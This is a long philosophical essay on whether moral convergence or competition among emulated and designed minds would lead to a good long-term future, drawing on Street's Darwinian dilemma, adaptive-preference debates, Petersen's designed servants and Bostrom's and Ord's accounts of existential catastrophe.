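*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines whether most people with power would come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and be strongly motivated to pursue it. The essay calls this "widespread, accurate, and motivational convergence". It assumes that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, so people would probably have to aim at that range to reach it.

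Convergence requires people to be motivated to do what is best as such, whatever that turns out to be. Suppose Alice helps the poor and believes that this is the best thing to do. If she would carry on even after learning that something else was better, she cares about the poor but not about doing what is best as such. Forethought thinks convergence is unlikely, but a surprising number of readers of earlier drafts thought it so likely that even a world dictator would have a good chance of creating a great future, since he would work out what was valuable and come to want it.

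People already agree on many moral questions, but this is weak evidence that they would agree in the end. Hedonists and desire theorists both favour good health because it helps people to enjoy life and to get what they want. If they had much more power to shape lives, hedonists might aim for unbroken bliss with hardly any preferences left, which desire theorists might think made lives worse. Agreement can also result from pressure to conform. In 1890, after the American government had pressed the Mormon Church to give up polygamy, the Church's president announced a revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. People also haven't reflected for very long, and their views may move further apart as they continue, just as two people who walk in different directions from the same spot are still close together after ten metres but could be far apart after a hundred miles.

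Advanced AI could correct factual mistakes and errors of reasoning, and it might be better at ethics than any human, but people would still have to want its advice. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out, not whether it is wrong. People may also disregard moral conclusions they expect they would reach on reflection. Forethought gives the example of buying a birthday present for your partner. You might suspect that after countless years of reflection you would see no reason to favour your partner over a stranger, but you would probably buy the present anyway.

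Greater wealth might make people more generous, because someone who already has every comfort gives up little by helping others. But some selfish wants have no natural limit, such as the desire to collect galaxies or to own more of them than a rival. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their fortunes, and that they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that income.

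Its main argument against convergence under realism is that the true moral view would probably seem strange, even alien, to most people. Internalists think believing an act is wrong always gives a person some motive to avoid it. If so, people who like their present lives have a reason not to learn the moral truth, just as they might avoid a lecture about giving to charity. Externalists think a person can sincerely believe an act is wrong and not care. In that case, a whole civilization could know the truth and ignore it.

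Nobody can say how strange the moral truth would be without knowing what it is, so this part of the argument is partly a guess. It is easier to believe that civilizations could know the truth without caring about it, since many people already think they should give more to charity and don't. Forethought lists evolutionary forces deciding the future among the things that could prevent a good outcome even after everyone had come to share the right values. For example, every employer might agree that the copied workers should have free evenings, but still lose contracts by granting them.

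### Street's dilemma

Selection might lead our descendants towards moral truth even if reflection did not. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that realists have no good account of how selection could do this. Realists, in her sense, believe that at least some truths about value hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, including those we would have after reflection.

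Street begins by claiming that natural selection has had a tremendous influence on what people value. A creature that saw danger as a reason to approach would soon die. People in very different cultures value their own survival, favour their children over strangers, and think they should repay help. Chimpanzees seem to feel a similar pull to help those who have groomed them or shared food. Street thinks our moral judgements grew out of simpler tendencies that our ancestors inherited, and that nobody inherits a finished judgement. If we had evolved more like lions, whose males often kill cubs that are not their own, our considered moral judgements would probably be very different.

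Realists then have to say how selection's influence on our values is related to the independent truths they believe in. If they say there is no relation, Street argues, most of our values are probably wrong. She compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which might arrive, but only by luck. She argues that thinking hard would not solve the problem if selection has contaminated all our values, because people can test a value only against their other values.

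The alternative, which Street calls the tracking account, is that our ancestors had more descendants because they could recognize moral truths. It is a scientific hypothesis, and she thinks it is worse than a simpler one, on which values work somewhat like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface. Parents who believed they should care for their children left more descendants because the belief led them to do so, and it would have had this effect whether or not it was true. The simpler hypothesis also makes the benefit clear. An animal that fails to notice a fire may burn to death, but a moral truth can't injure an animal that fails to notice it. The simpler hypothesis can also explain our tendency to treat outsiders worse. Many people now regard that tendency as a mistake, and if they are right, we can't explain it by saying that our ancestors recognized a moral truth.

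Street concludes that value ultimately depends on the attitudes of creatures that value things. She admits that her evolutionary claims are speculative and that her argument holds only if they are roughly right. But she thinks that any good causal explanation of our values that did not mention moral truths, such as a cultural one, would create the same difficulty.

The dilemma counts against expecting future competition to improve moral knowledge. Among emulations, the values that spread would be those that made their holders cheaper to run or more attractive to copy. An employer who copies a worker for her devotion to the job will do so whether or not that devotion is good. But the dilemma is just as much a problem for a realist who dismisses the copied workers' values as mere products of selection, because selection shaped his own values too.

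### How realists reply

Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, accepts that realists must explain why our beliefs about value match independent truths. He proposes a pre-established harmony, in which a third factor explains the match and neither the beliefs nor the truths cause the other. He assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection favours beliefs that help creatures survive, so it will tend to favour beliefs that point towards something good, even though moral truths play no causal role. An obvious objection is that selection would have led us to think survival was good whether or not it was, so the explanation starts from one of the beliefs in dispute.

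Even if Enoch is right about our ancestors, the match between evolved attitudes and moral truth might not last. It requires that what spreads also survives, and that survival goes along with other good things. In Hanson's emulation economy, selection would favour short-lived copies who didn't mind ending. If survival is good, selection would then be spreading an attitude that conflicts with what is good.

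The philosopher Michael Huemer defends moral realism with evidence from history. Over several centuries, many societies have turned against slavery and torture and given women more rights. He thinks the best explanation of this broad movement towards liberal values is that people have gradually recognized moral truths. If he is right, moral knowledge can grow without help from natural selection, and it might go on growing.

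Forethought gives other explanations for the same trend. It may have been one large, accidental wave, and a German victory in the Second World War might have left the world with much more authoritarian values. Liberal attitudes may help industrial and post-industrial economies grow, but that would be no reason for them to last once human labour had lost its economic value. Trade and the fear of war may also have encouraged countries to conform. The record is mixed too, since factory farming did not exist in 1900. Huemer's explanation could still be partly right, but the trend occurred among people who had some time to argue and some interest in arguing. Workers whom employers copy because they care about little but their work may have neither the time nor the interest.

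Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer accept that evolution casts doubt on many moral beliefs, such as the belief that we should put our relatives first, but they exempt the principle that everyone's good matters equally. Selection would hardly have favoured real concern for distant strangers, so they think we grasp this principle through reason, a general ability that evolved because it was useful for other things. Street considers the idea that moral knowledge, like astrophysics, is a by-product of some other ability, but replies that such a specialized capacity is no more likely to arise by accident than the human eye. This comparison is weaker if the capacity is just general reasoning, though she can still ask where the first evaluative premise comes from.

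If de Lazari-Radek and Singer are right, our descendants could discover by thinking that everyone matters equally. This principle is protected from Street's argument because concern for everyone did not help our ancestors leave descendants. For the same reason, it may not help emulations get copied, however many of them believe in it. Christiano's patient altruists might be an exception, but Crawford's fanatics were also patient, and Forethought adds that it might even be right to care less about the distant future.

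Other philosophers defend the idea that evolution tracks moral truth directly. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to this idea fail. Dogramaci (2022) argues that, as far as philosophy can show, evolution is as likely to explain why our moral judgements are reliable as why our senses are. If so, realists can resist Street's dilemma. But a reliable sense can disappear when it stops being useful, as sight did in fish that settled in dark caves. Moral understanding could decline in the same way in an economy that didn't reward it.

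### How far cooperation helps

The most plausible link between winning and moral truth is cooperation. Some philosophers hold that moral facts are facts about cooperation and the practices that support it. Groups that understood these facts would work together better and could outgrow groups that didn't. Street replies to theories of this kind that somebody has to decide which natural facts are the moral ones. People would make that decision using the values that selection gave them, so we would still have to ask whether those values track moral truth.

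We can think that honesty and gratitude are both good and useful without settling that dispute. But they are useful mainly towards those who can return a favour or take revenge. Suppose that helping someone costs you $2 and a favour in return is worth $10. You gain on average if the chance of a return is above 20%. If the other party can never repay you or harm you, the chance is zero, however badly they need the help. Selection for cooperation could therefore make the owners of hardware fair to one another while they neglect the minds that run on it.

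Forethought sees the same limit in past moral progress. Much of it happened because mistreated groups persuaded, protested and went on strike. Chickens can't do any of this, and people kill about 200 million of them a day. Designers could also create digital minds that never complained about servitude and even enjoyed it, although it might still be wrong. The copied workers are not slaves, but they too wouldn't pressure anyone to ask whether their lives were missing something.

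Some goods don't depend on fairness to others. Almost any ambitious civilization will need knowledge and feats of engineering, and if these are valuable in themselves, competition will produce some value without anyone intending it. But people who want a thing only for its usefulness tend to produce less of it. Someone who loves books for their own sake will probably own far more than someone who only wants to be well read. A firm that funds physics because it improves engines has no reason to fund a discovery with no practical use.

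### What winning tells us about worth

As Bostrom's example of the plague showed, winning does not make the winner good. He suspects that few people would openly defend the view that it does, but that some hold a version of it as a vague respect for the natural order. He also points out that laws and institutions partly determine who is fit. If a government taxed firms that replaced whole minds with rented modules, a different kind of agent might win, but it is hard to believe that the tax would change which kind was better.

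Winning could still be some evidence of worth if fitness and goodness tended to go together. To illustrate how much, suppose there are 1,000 possible ways to organize a civilization and competition always picks the fittest. Suppose also that fitness and goodness each follow a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.3 between them. We can measure both in standard deviations, the usual unit for how far something lies from the average. The fittest of 1,000 options will on average lie about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean for fitness. Its expected goodness is

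0.3 × 3.24 ≈ 0.97,

or about 1 standard deviation above the mean. Someone who could choose the best option directly would expect 3.2.

Competition in this example does better than picking at random, but the winner still has about a 16% chance of being worse than average. The difference between competition and choosing for goodness matters more if only a few options are really good. Suppose a civilization is excellent if its goodness is at least 3 standard deviations above the mean, which is true of about one option in 740. The fittest of the 1,000 would be excellent less than 2% of the time, while someone choosing for goodness would find an excellent option about 74% of the time. More competition would help only a little. With a million options, the winner's expected fitness would rise from 3.2 to about 4.9, but its expected goodness would rise from 1 to about 1.5.

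The correlation of 0.3 is invented, and nobody has measured the real one. The example also assumes that the options are independent and that the correlation is as strong among the fittest options as among ordinary ones. The last assumption is the most doubtful. Moderate competition may favour healthy, well-rested workers, which is good for them and their employers, but much stronger competition may favour workers edited so that they never need rest. If the link between fitness and goodness weakens or reverses at the extremes, the winner could be no better than a random choice, or worse.

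### What anti-realists can say about a drifted future

Anti-realists deny that there are moral truths independent of everyone's attitudes, so they expect no such truth to draw different civilizations together. Forethought thinks that even people who start with similar values might end up with different ones. Two people could both become utilitarians who want to maximize happiness and still disagree about which experiences are happiest and which physical systems produce them most efficiently. Forethought thinks shared human preferences are too loose to settle such exact questions, so it doubts the common expectation that humans would agree after reflection while AIs and aliens would not. An anti-realist therefore can't assume that emulations would come to share her values just because they began as copies of people.

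Under anti-realism, some futures can still be better than others. On one kind of view, which Street uses as an example, a person's judgement is true if it would survive scrutiny in the light of that person's other values. The judge can therefore be right that the copied workers' world is a poor one, if his judgement would survive such scrutiny. Whether he can also say that the workers are mistaken depends on why they don't care about friendship. If they wrongly believe that friends would make them worse at their jobs, and would want friends once they learned otherwise, they are mistaken by their own standards. If their indifference survived full scrutiny, neither side would have made an error. Street describes two communities that use the word "good" for different things and argues that, on such a view, they are talking past each other. The judge may still work to prevent the workers' world,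 since people can oppose an outcome without thinking that its supporters have reasoned badly.

The two sides have more in common when it comes to suffering. Street suggests that a sensation counts as pain only if the creature that has it unreflectively takes it as a reason to make it stop. She mentions patients who, after certain drugs or operations, report the same sensation as before but no longer mind it. If she is right, a worker in pain already has an attitude against her own pain, however strange her other values have become. A judge who objects to hidden misery in the workers' world therefore relies on an attitude the workers share. If an owner removed that attitude from a worker but left the sensation, she would not be in pain by Street's definition, though the judge might still object to what the owner had done to her mind.

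Some people care less about the far future if they come to doubt that there is any moral truth for different beings to find. William MacAskill, who co-wrote the Forethought essay, says the stakes seem much lower to him if minds with different starting points would never agree. He expects his considered preferences would then be closer to common sense and less concerned with events on a cosmic scale. Another anti-realist might care about distant galaxies as much as ever, and would not be mistaken either.

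## Judging by whether descendants get what they want

If no moral truth will guide our descendants, a judge could leave the verdict to them. On this standard, a future is good to the extent that the people living in it get what they want. This seems respectful, since they are the ones who have to live there. The judge also needs no opinion about whose values are correct, because he judges a worker who wants to repair software and a dancer who wants to dance by whether each gets what they want. William James said that we ought to satisfy any demand of any creature, however weak, unless another creature demands the opposite. Fehige and Wessels (1998) print the passage at the front of *Preferences*, a collection of essays, next to John Rawls's warning that, in matters of justice, the strength of a desire no more shows that we should satisfy it than the strength of a conviction shows that it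 is true.

Some competitive futures would fail even this standard. Suppose selection produces a population in which everyone wants ten successors. Once resources run out and numbers stop growing, each person has one successor on average, so most will be disappointed. A desire for rank creates the same problem, since only one worker can be the most copied. The copied workers avoid this problem because they want little except work, which they have plenty of. They seem to be the ideal case for the standard, so they are a good test of it.

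### Sour grapes

In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), asked why people's wants should settle what is just when people adjust their wants to what they can get. If only the fox's present wishes count, he loses nothing by being kept from the grapes, but he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them. A preference formed by adjusting to limited options is called an adaptive preference. Elster objected that such preferences are not autonomous, except when people deliberately train themselves to want less, as the Stoics did.

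Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum worry more about self-denial, according to *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance*, which discusses young people who turned down higher education. People who have long gone without may stop noticing what they lack, so their own reports of how they are doing can mislead. In one survey Sen cites, taken near Calcutta the year after the Bengal famine of 1943, almost half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but hardly any widows did. Sen and Nussbaum therefore consider what people have reason to value as well as what they do value. But then somebody has to decide what the copied workers have reason to value, and the judge chose to go by what they want in order to avoid that decision.

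In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader calls a preference adaptive only if it conflicts with a basic level of flourishing, the person formed it in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and she would probably not have formed it in better ones. A woman who always eats last and least in a poor household may have such a preference. Khader concludes that others have a reason to talk to her and improve her circumstances, not that she can't think for herself.

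Other philosophers think much of this suspicion is misplaced. Donald Bruckner argues in *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) that many preferences dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. He distinguishes these from the rest by the agent's own appraisal of them. For example, a runner who ruins her knee and takes up chess may think about the change and be glad of it. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, notes that few commentators would disregard adaptive preferences altogether.

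### Beings who never wanted anything else

The fox in the fable wanted the grapes before he gave up on them, but some of our descendants may never have wanted what they lack. Whether the objection applies to the copied workers depends on how they came to want so little.

Suppose a worker loved music but had no time for it, and after some years she stopped caring. She is in the same position as the fox. If her employer gave her free evenings and her love of music came back, we would know that she had stopped caring only because she had no time for it.

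If the indifference came from selection, because employers copied people who never cared for music, nobody has given anything up, so Elster's complaint applies to no one. Khader's may not apply either. If the five hundred originals grew up with concerts and friends and were indifferent to both, bad conditions did not cause their indifference. Sen and Nussbaum could still object, but only by arguing that the workers have reason to value music even if they don't want it.

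Owners might also design the workers' wants. An owner who deletes a worker's love of music does to her by force what circumstances did to the fox, but an owner who builds a new mind without that love takes nothing from anyone.

In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), the best-known picture of designed contentment, planners make people content mostly by taking things away from them. Nurses let babies from the Delta caste, which does menial work, crawl towards books and roses, then terrify them with sirens and electric shocks until they hate both, because the planners don't want Deltas to waste time reading or to enjoy flowers that cost nothing. Technicians also stunt the embryos of the lowest caste by depriving them of oxygen. A reader can object on behalf of the babies because they liked the roses first, but it is harder to object on behalf of a mind that is content without anyone having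 shocked or stunted it.

### Servants made to love serving

The philosopher Steve Petersen defends the creation of such minds. In *Designing People to Serve*, he imagines a machine that makes people to order, from flesh or metal, with whatever inborn desires the customer selects. He finds it hard to say what would be wrong with using it to make an ordinary baby, or someone born with a passion for mathematics. He then asks what would be wrong with making a person who enjoys clean, folded laundry as much as we enjoy a fine meal.

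One answer is that the laundry lover would not be free. Petersen replies that natural selection might one day produce humans with a much stronger desire for art, and we would not call them less free than we are. The machine could make an exact duplicate of one of these people now, and he argues that if the evolved person is free, the duplicate must be too. He adds that the laundry lover could reason her way out of her craving, as Gandhi reasoned his way out of eating, and that it would then be wrong to make her carry on. If the laundry ran out, we would have to provide more for her, even if that meant dirtying clothes unnecessarily.

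If Petersen is right, anyone who accepts contented workers that competition produced should also accept identical workers that a company built. But someone who is sure that the built workers are a bad outcome can use the same argument to conclude that the evolved ones are too. The argument also compares only the finished people. A company that profits from its servants has a reason to leave out any desire that would cost it money, including the desire to complain. And in a competitive economy, a worker who wants only to do laundry can't count on anyone to bring her dirty clothes when demand falls.

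Petersen also considers whether a life of laundry is unfulfilling. John Stuart Mill held that the higher of two pleasures is the one preferred by people who have experienced both, and the laundry lover might watch a good production of Shakespeare and still prefer folding. Even if a sculptor's life would be better, making the laundry lover wrongs nobody, since pressing the sculptor button would have produced a different person. Petersen allows that making her might still be worse if we had to choose between them. But if we can press both buttons, we are only adding another worthwhile life. If that were wrong, he says, ordinary people would have to stop having children as soon as the machine could make people capable of higher pleasures.

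This defence works less well for the copied workers, because at subsistence there is no spare hardware, so nobody can press both buttons. Each computer that runs a worker could instead have run someone with a fuller life, like the sculptor.

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, reply to Petersen with a case from the novelist Douglas Adams. A talking cow whose whole aim in life is to be eaten comes to a restaurant table, recommends its own rump, and takes offence when a diner orders salad. They object that the cow deserves as much consideration as the diners, yet values its life less than their meal. They do not base this on the happier life the cow could have had in a meadow, because parents have no duty to create the happiest possible children either. They blame the cow's designers, and propose that any AI with human-like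 moral status should be able to appreciate its own worth.

By this rule, much depends on why a copied worker accepts being switched off when a task is done. If she believes that another copy will carry on her life, she may be mistaken, but she does not obviously undervalue herself. If she thinks her life matters less than the few minutes of computing time her employer would save, she undervalues herself, as the cow does.

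Schwitzgebel and Garza find another of their cases harder. Sun Probe is a conscious spacecraft that wakes in orbit and immediately begins a joyful three-day dive into the Sun to collect scientific data, because its makers gave it that desire. Second Probe grows up with robot parents, goes to school, considers other ways to live, and eventually chooses the same dive for much the same reasons. Schwitzgebel and Garza think Second Probe's choice is more its own. They propose that minds able to reflect on their values should have time to explore other values and perhaps change their own. Two other papers also reject designed servitude. *Against Willing Servitude* (Bales 2024) argues that designing willing servants with moral status would violate their autonomy, and *What's Wrong with Designing People to Serve?* (2019) argues that creating obedient servants with human-level intelligence is unethical.

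The copied workers partly resemble both probes. A worker who began running this morning went straight to her task, as Sun Probe did. But if nobody has edited her, she remembers growing up and choosing a career, and her original really made those choices. If her owner has removed all her other interests, she may have the same memories and believe that she chose this life, when it actually resulted from the edit.

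Exploring other values also takes time and money. Schwitzgebel and Garza admit that minds free to change their values might be less useful to their makers and more dangerous.

### Whether satisfying a created desire adds value

Even if nothing is wrong with how the workers got their desires, satisfying those desires may add no value. Parfit imagines someone giving you a drug whose only effect is that you wake each morning with a strong desire for more of it, which you can satisfy immediately. You would satisfy a desire every day, but Parfit thought it implausible that you would be better off. In another example, someone paints the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and gives Kate a pill that makes her wish it were red. This does not seem to benefit her.

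The second example is Christoph Fehige's. Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, argues that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as not having the preference at all. In a sentence quoted in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism*, he says that we do no good "by creating satisfied extra preferences". A frustrated preference, however, makes things worse. If *s* is the number of someone's satisfied desires, *f* is the number of frustrated ones, and all of them are equally strong, the two ways of scoring a life are

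usual desire theory: *s* − *f*

Fehige's view: −*f*

Suppose each copied worker has 1,000 desires over her life and 990 of them come true. She scores 980 on the usual theory and −10 on Fehige's view. If we add up the lives, the trillion workers score 9.8 × 10¹⁴ on the usual theory and −10¹³ on Fehige's view. Ten billion people with 100 frustrated desires each would score −10¹² on his view, so their world would be less bad than the workers', even though each of them would have more frustrated desires than a worker. An empty universe would score zero on his view, which is better than either world.

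Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, calls Fehige's view radically pessimistic. It implies that a perfectly satisfied life is no better for the person than never having been born, and that a life with even one unsatisfied desire is worse than never having been born. Fehige accepts this, but most people won't. Anyone who rejects the workers' world on his grounds must also accept that the happiest human lives are no better for the people living them than never having been born.

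Dietz gives other reasons to think that gaining a new desire and having it satisfied can be good for someone. We seem to benefit friends when we introduce them to a hobby they come to love. A newborn has no wishes about the distant future, yet death deprives it of a great deal. But if more satisfied desires were always better, the easiest way to improve the universe might be to fill it with minds that want the nearest rock to stay where it is.

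Satisfying a desire can seem to benefit someone even when the desire has the wrong kind of cause, which makes it awkward to take a middle position that ignores such desires. Heathwood, in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, defends the usual theory against exceptions of this kind, including one for artificially aroused desires. Dietz gives the example of a hypnotist who makes a woman want a copy of *The Song of Roland*. The hypnosis may have done her no good, but now that she wants the book, it seems that giving it to her would. Similarly, once the copied workers exist, we have a reason to give them what they want, even if their wants were no reason to create them.

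Dietz considers making this difference part of the theory. Someone deciding whether to create a desire would then ignore its satisfaction, while everyone else would count it. People who could still prevent the workers' world could not cite the workers' satisfaction as a reason to allow it, but someone who found the workers already running would have to count it. Dietz thinks this is a serious drawback, because how well a person's life went would depend on who was asking and when.

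### Which descendants pass

The objections to adaptive and designed desires do not apply to some contented descendants. The table compares five kinds of worker, all of whom say they have what they want.

| Descendant | Kept her earlier wants | Knows other ways to live | Values her own life | Can afford to change her mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker who lost her love of music for lack of time | No | Yes | Probably | No |
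| Unedited copy of a lifelong enthusiast, at subsistence | Yes | Yes, through her original's memories | Probably | No |
| Worker whose owner removed her other interests | No | Remembers them without their appeal | Depends on the edit | No |
| Petersen's laundry lover | Yes, she had no others | Only if she tries them | Yes, if her makers allowed it | Only if her makers provide for it |
| Unedited enthusiast with savings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

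Only the enthusiast with savings clearly passes every test. Her satisfaction counts in full on the usual desire theory, but on Fehige's view her best possible score is zero, as it is for everyone.

The unedited copied worker comes close, and differs from her mainly in income. If the worker decided after a century that she would like to try painting, nobody would stop her, but she could not pay her hardware rent while she learned. If she earned 5% more than the rent and saved the difference, she would need twenty years to pay for one year of doing something else. A rival copy who never expected to want a year off could do the same job for the rent alone, and would get the work.

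## Whether losing our values would be an existential catastrophe

Writers on the long-term future use the term "existential catastrophe" for extinction and for any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Whether a competitive future counts as one depends on what else was possible as well as on how its inhabitants live. Someone who fully counts the copied workers' satisfaction may still think their world is a terrible loss, because the matter and energy that keep them running could have supported something much better.

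### How writers on risk classify it

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorts existential disasters into four groups. A bang is a sudden extinction. In a crunch, people survive but never reach a much more advanced stage of civilization. In a shriek, they reach it, but only in a very narrow form, such as a permanent tyranny. In a whimper, an advanced civilization arises and then gradually and irrevocably evolves until the things we value have disappeared or survive at only a tiny fraction of what was achievable. He worries most about whimpers caused by competition. He warns that nobody may be able to stop the process once it begins, so the decisions that matter might come long before anyone notices a loss.

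Bostrom was unsure about the case in which almost perfectly secure property rights let eudaimonic agents keep what they own while their share of everything shrinks. In 2002 he wrote that this might or might not be a whimper, depending on how much potential went to waste, but in 2004 he called it a disaster.

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, redrew the categories and introduced one called flawed realization, in which humanity reaches technological maturity (nearly the greatest productivity and control over nature that is feasible) but in a "dismally and irremediably flawed" way. This means that only a small part of the possible value can follow and that nobody can feasibly put it right. Some flawed realizations start well and decay, and the causes he lists include harmful competition among machine intelligences and a wasteful race to settle space. Others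 never put the technology to good use. One of his examples is a future that has vast numbers of very happy minds but lacks some other crucial ingredient, which describes the copied workers well if they are as content as they say.

A strange or unpleasant future is not necessarily an existential catastrophe. Bostrom uses "humanity" for all intelligent life that began on Earth, so our descendants could stop being human without a catastrophe, and it might be a catastrophe if they never could. The loss also has to last. He expects a civilization to need billions of years to reach even 1% of the resources it could eventually control, so he calls a delay of several million years brief. Hanson's emulation era lasts a year or two, so however wretched it was, it would be an existential catastrophe only if it determined what came afterwards.

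Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, describes losing our potential as getting locked into a bad set of futures. One kind is an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilization survives in a terrible form "with little or no value". According to the EA Forum's *Dystopia*, Ord divides dystopias by whether none, some or most of the people living in them want them. In the entry's example of a dystopia nobody wants, taken from Scott Alexander, two rules require everyone to give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day and to unite to kill anyone who breaks either rule. Everyone hates the system, but nobody dares to be the first to stop.

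Competition can produce a dystopia of this kind as long as it doesn't change what people want. Once selection has produced people who like the resulting world, most of its inhabitants want it to continue. If the copied workers live in a dystopia, it is one they want, even though almost nobody alive today would have chosen it.

Dafoe calls the loss of our values through competition "value erosion." Assadi treats it as a possible existential risk and points out that even a good future could be an existential catastrophe if it fell far short of what would ideally have been possible. Possible futures differ enormously in how many people they contain and how well those people live. Since fitness and goodness are imperfectly correlated, the future that competition produces may be far from the best of these.

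### A scale from extinction to the best future

We can rate futures on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 100. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) define the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and they define value using gambles. Rating a competitive future at 10 means being indifferent between getting it for certain and taking a gamble with a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. Anyone who would prefer the competitive future to this gamble rates that future above 10.

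If the best feasible future is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, a competitive future worth 10 loses 90 points, nine tenths of what extinction would lose. In that sense, losing our values could be nearly as bad as dying out. But this comparison assumes that we could otherwise have had the best feasible future. If the realistic alternative is worth only 12, competition loses 2 points and extinction loses 12. The alternative may also be uncertain. If it has a 20% chance of being worth 100 and an 80% chance of being worth 5, it is worth 24 on average, and competition loses 14.

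By Bostrom's definition, a permanent future worth 10 is an existential catastrophe in all three cases, because he compares it with what was possible rather than what was likely. We therefore can't tell from the label how much we would gain by preventing that future. The gain also depends on whether anyone can prevent it. Assadi measures this as the chance of value erosion if nobody tries to prevent it, minus the chance if people make the best reasonable effort. He suspects that the difference is small, because if competition shapes history more than decisions do, our decisions may not change much. Lowering the chance from 40% to 38% would gain 1.8 points on average if the alternative is worth 100, but only 0.04 if it is worth 12.

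An existential catastrophe need not leave the future worthless, though readers often take "existential" to mean that. A future worth 10 could contain trillions of good lives. A contributor to the *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* worries that describing futures as fractions of the best one makes those with small fractions sound barren or hollow. Even without any harm or pain, our own world might achieve only a tiny fraction of the best future's value, but few people would call it barren.

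Writers define "existential catastrophe" differently. Moorhouse and MacAskill reserve it for futures of near-zero value, so a future worth 10 would count as one under Bostrom's definition but not under theirs. It is clearer to state the future's value and the alternative it is compared with. Whether that value is above zero, making the future better than nothing, is a separate question.

### Whether most good-looking futures fall far short

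How bad a future worth 10 is also depends on what the other futures we might get are worth. It would be an unusual disaster if most futures in which humanity survives were worth 70 or 80, but lucky if most were worth 2 or 3.

Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile, so that losing one dimension of it can ruin a future that keeps the others, supports the more pessimistic picture. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest a simple model in which this could happen, with the value of the future as a product of separate factors. With five factors, each between 0 and 1,

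*V* = *f*<sub>1</sub> × *f*<sub>2</sub> × *f*<sub>3</sub> × *f*<sub>4</sub> × *f*<sub>5</sub>.

If a future's value is the product of its scores on five factors, a competitive future could look terrible next to the best future but quite good next to a typical one. A future that scores 0.95 on four factors and 0.1 on the fifth has an average score of 0.78 but a value of only 0.08. If the factors are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the best future in a thousand has a value of about 0.48, while a future better than three quarters of the others has a value of 0.034, or 7% as much. If the best in a thousand is set at 100, a competitive future worth 10 would be better than about four fifths of the others.

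Moorhouse and MacAskill also doubt that a future full of things we value would be enough. They imagine a "common-sense utopia" with a hundred billion people alive at any time, all free and very happy, with no war and minimal suffering among animals and digital minds. This utopia could still miss most of the value that was possible. If value grows in proportion to the resources that people use well, even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the value of the best feasible future, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. The utopia's people might also have the wrong theory of well-being, or wrongly believe that owning digital minds is permissible.

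Some of these mistakes would happen by default under competition. If whoever reaches a star first may keep it, control of space could go to the few who are most willing and able to grab it. A society might adopt this rule after a debate, but settlers in a race would follow it even if no one had adopted it.

One objection is that value cannot keep growing with size, since a billion happy galaxies may be hardly better than one. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that this makes little difference if the limit applies to the value of the whole universe. The universe probably contains a vast number of other civilizations, so ours can change the total only slightly. Over such a small range, value would rise almost in proportion to what we add, even if it levels off at larger scales.

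If the limit applies only to the difference humanity makes, the result depends on how we combine good and bad. Suppose we count them separately, each with a limit of the same size, and the common-sense utopia reaches half the limit for good. If one in ten of the trillion copied workers were as miserable as the utopia's people are happy, their misery would reach half the limit for bad. The total then could not exceed half the maximum, however many happy workers there were.

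If we instead subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit, many futures come close to the best. But then a million galaxies of misery balanced by a million galaxies of happiness would be no better than extinction, and adding one utopia around a single star would make the whole future mostly great. These implications are a good reason to doubt that version, though they are less troubling for someone whose moral view has no exact formula. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that some reasonable views do not fit their framework, because some futures cannot be compared under those views.

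Their conclusion is also hard to accept when stated as a gamble. It implies that we should prefer a 60% chance of a near-best future, with a 40% chance of extinction, to the certainty of any one of many futures that seem wonderful. They admit that this isn't intuitively obvious, but suggest that we overrate goals that are just within reach, and that people living in one of these wonderful futures would come to see how much better it could be. That is probably true, but seeing that a world could be much better doesn't show that the possible improvement is worth more than everything already achieved.

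The model's low estimate also depends heavily on multiplying the factors, and less on treating them as independent. If all five factors rose and fell together, perhaps because a society wise enough to get one right would get them all right, the average future would still be worth only about 17% of the best in a thousand. If value were the average of the factors instead of their product, that figure would be about 58%. Moorhouse and MacAskill support multiplication by pointing to people whose lives go well in every way except for severe depression or chronic pain, which can spoil much of the rest. But depression makes it harder to enjoy anything else, while a contented worker without friends is still content. Someone who thinks friendship adds to the value of a life, rather than multiplying the value of everything else in it, will rate the copied workers' world much higher.

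A narrow target is not always hard to hit. As Forethought points out in the companion essay, very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers aim to build them. Natural selection produced wings without an engineer, although very few possible genomes produce them. Competition can also hit narrow targets, but the ones it hits are those that help competitors win.

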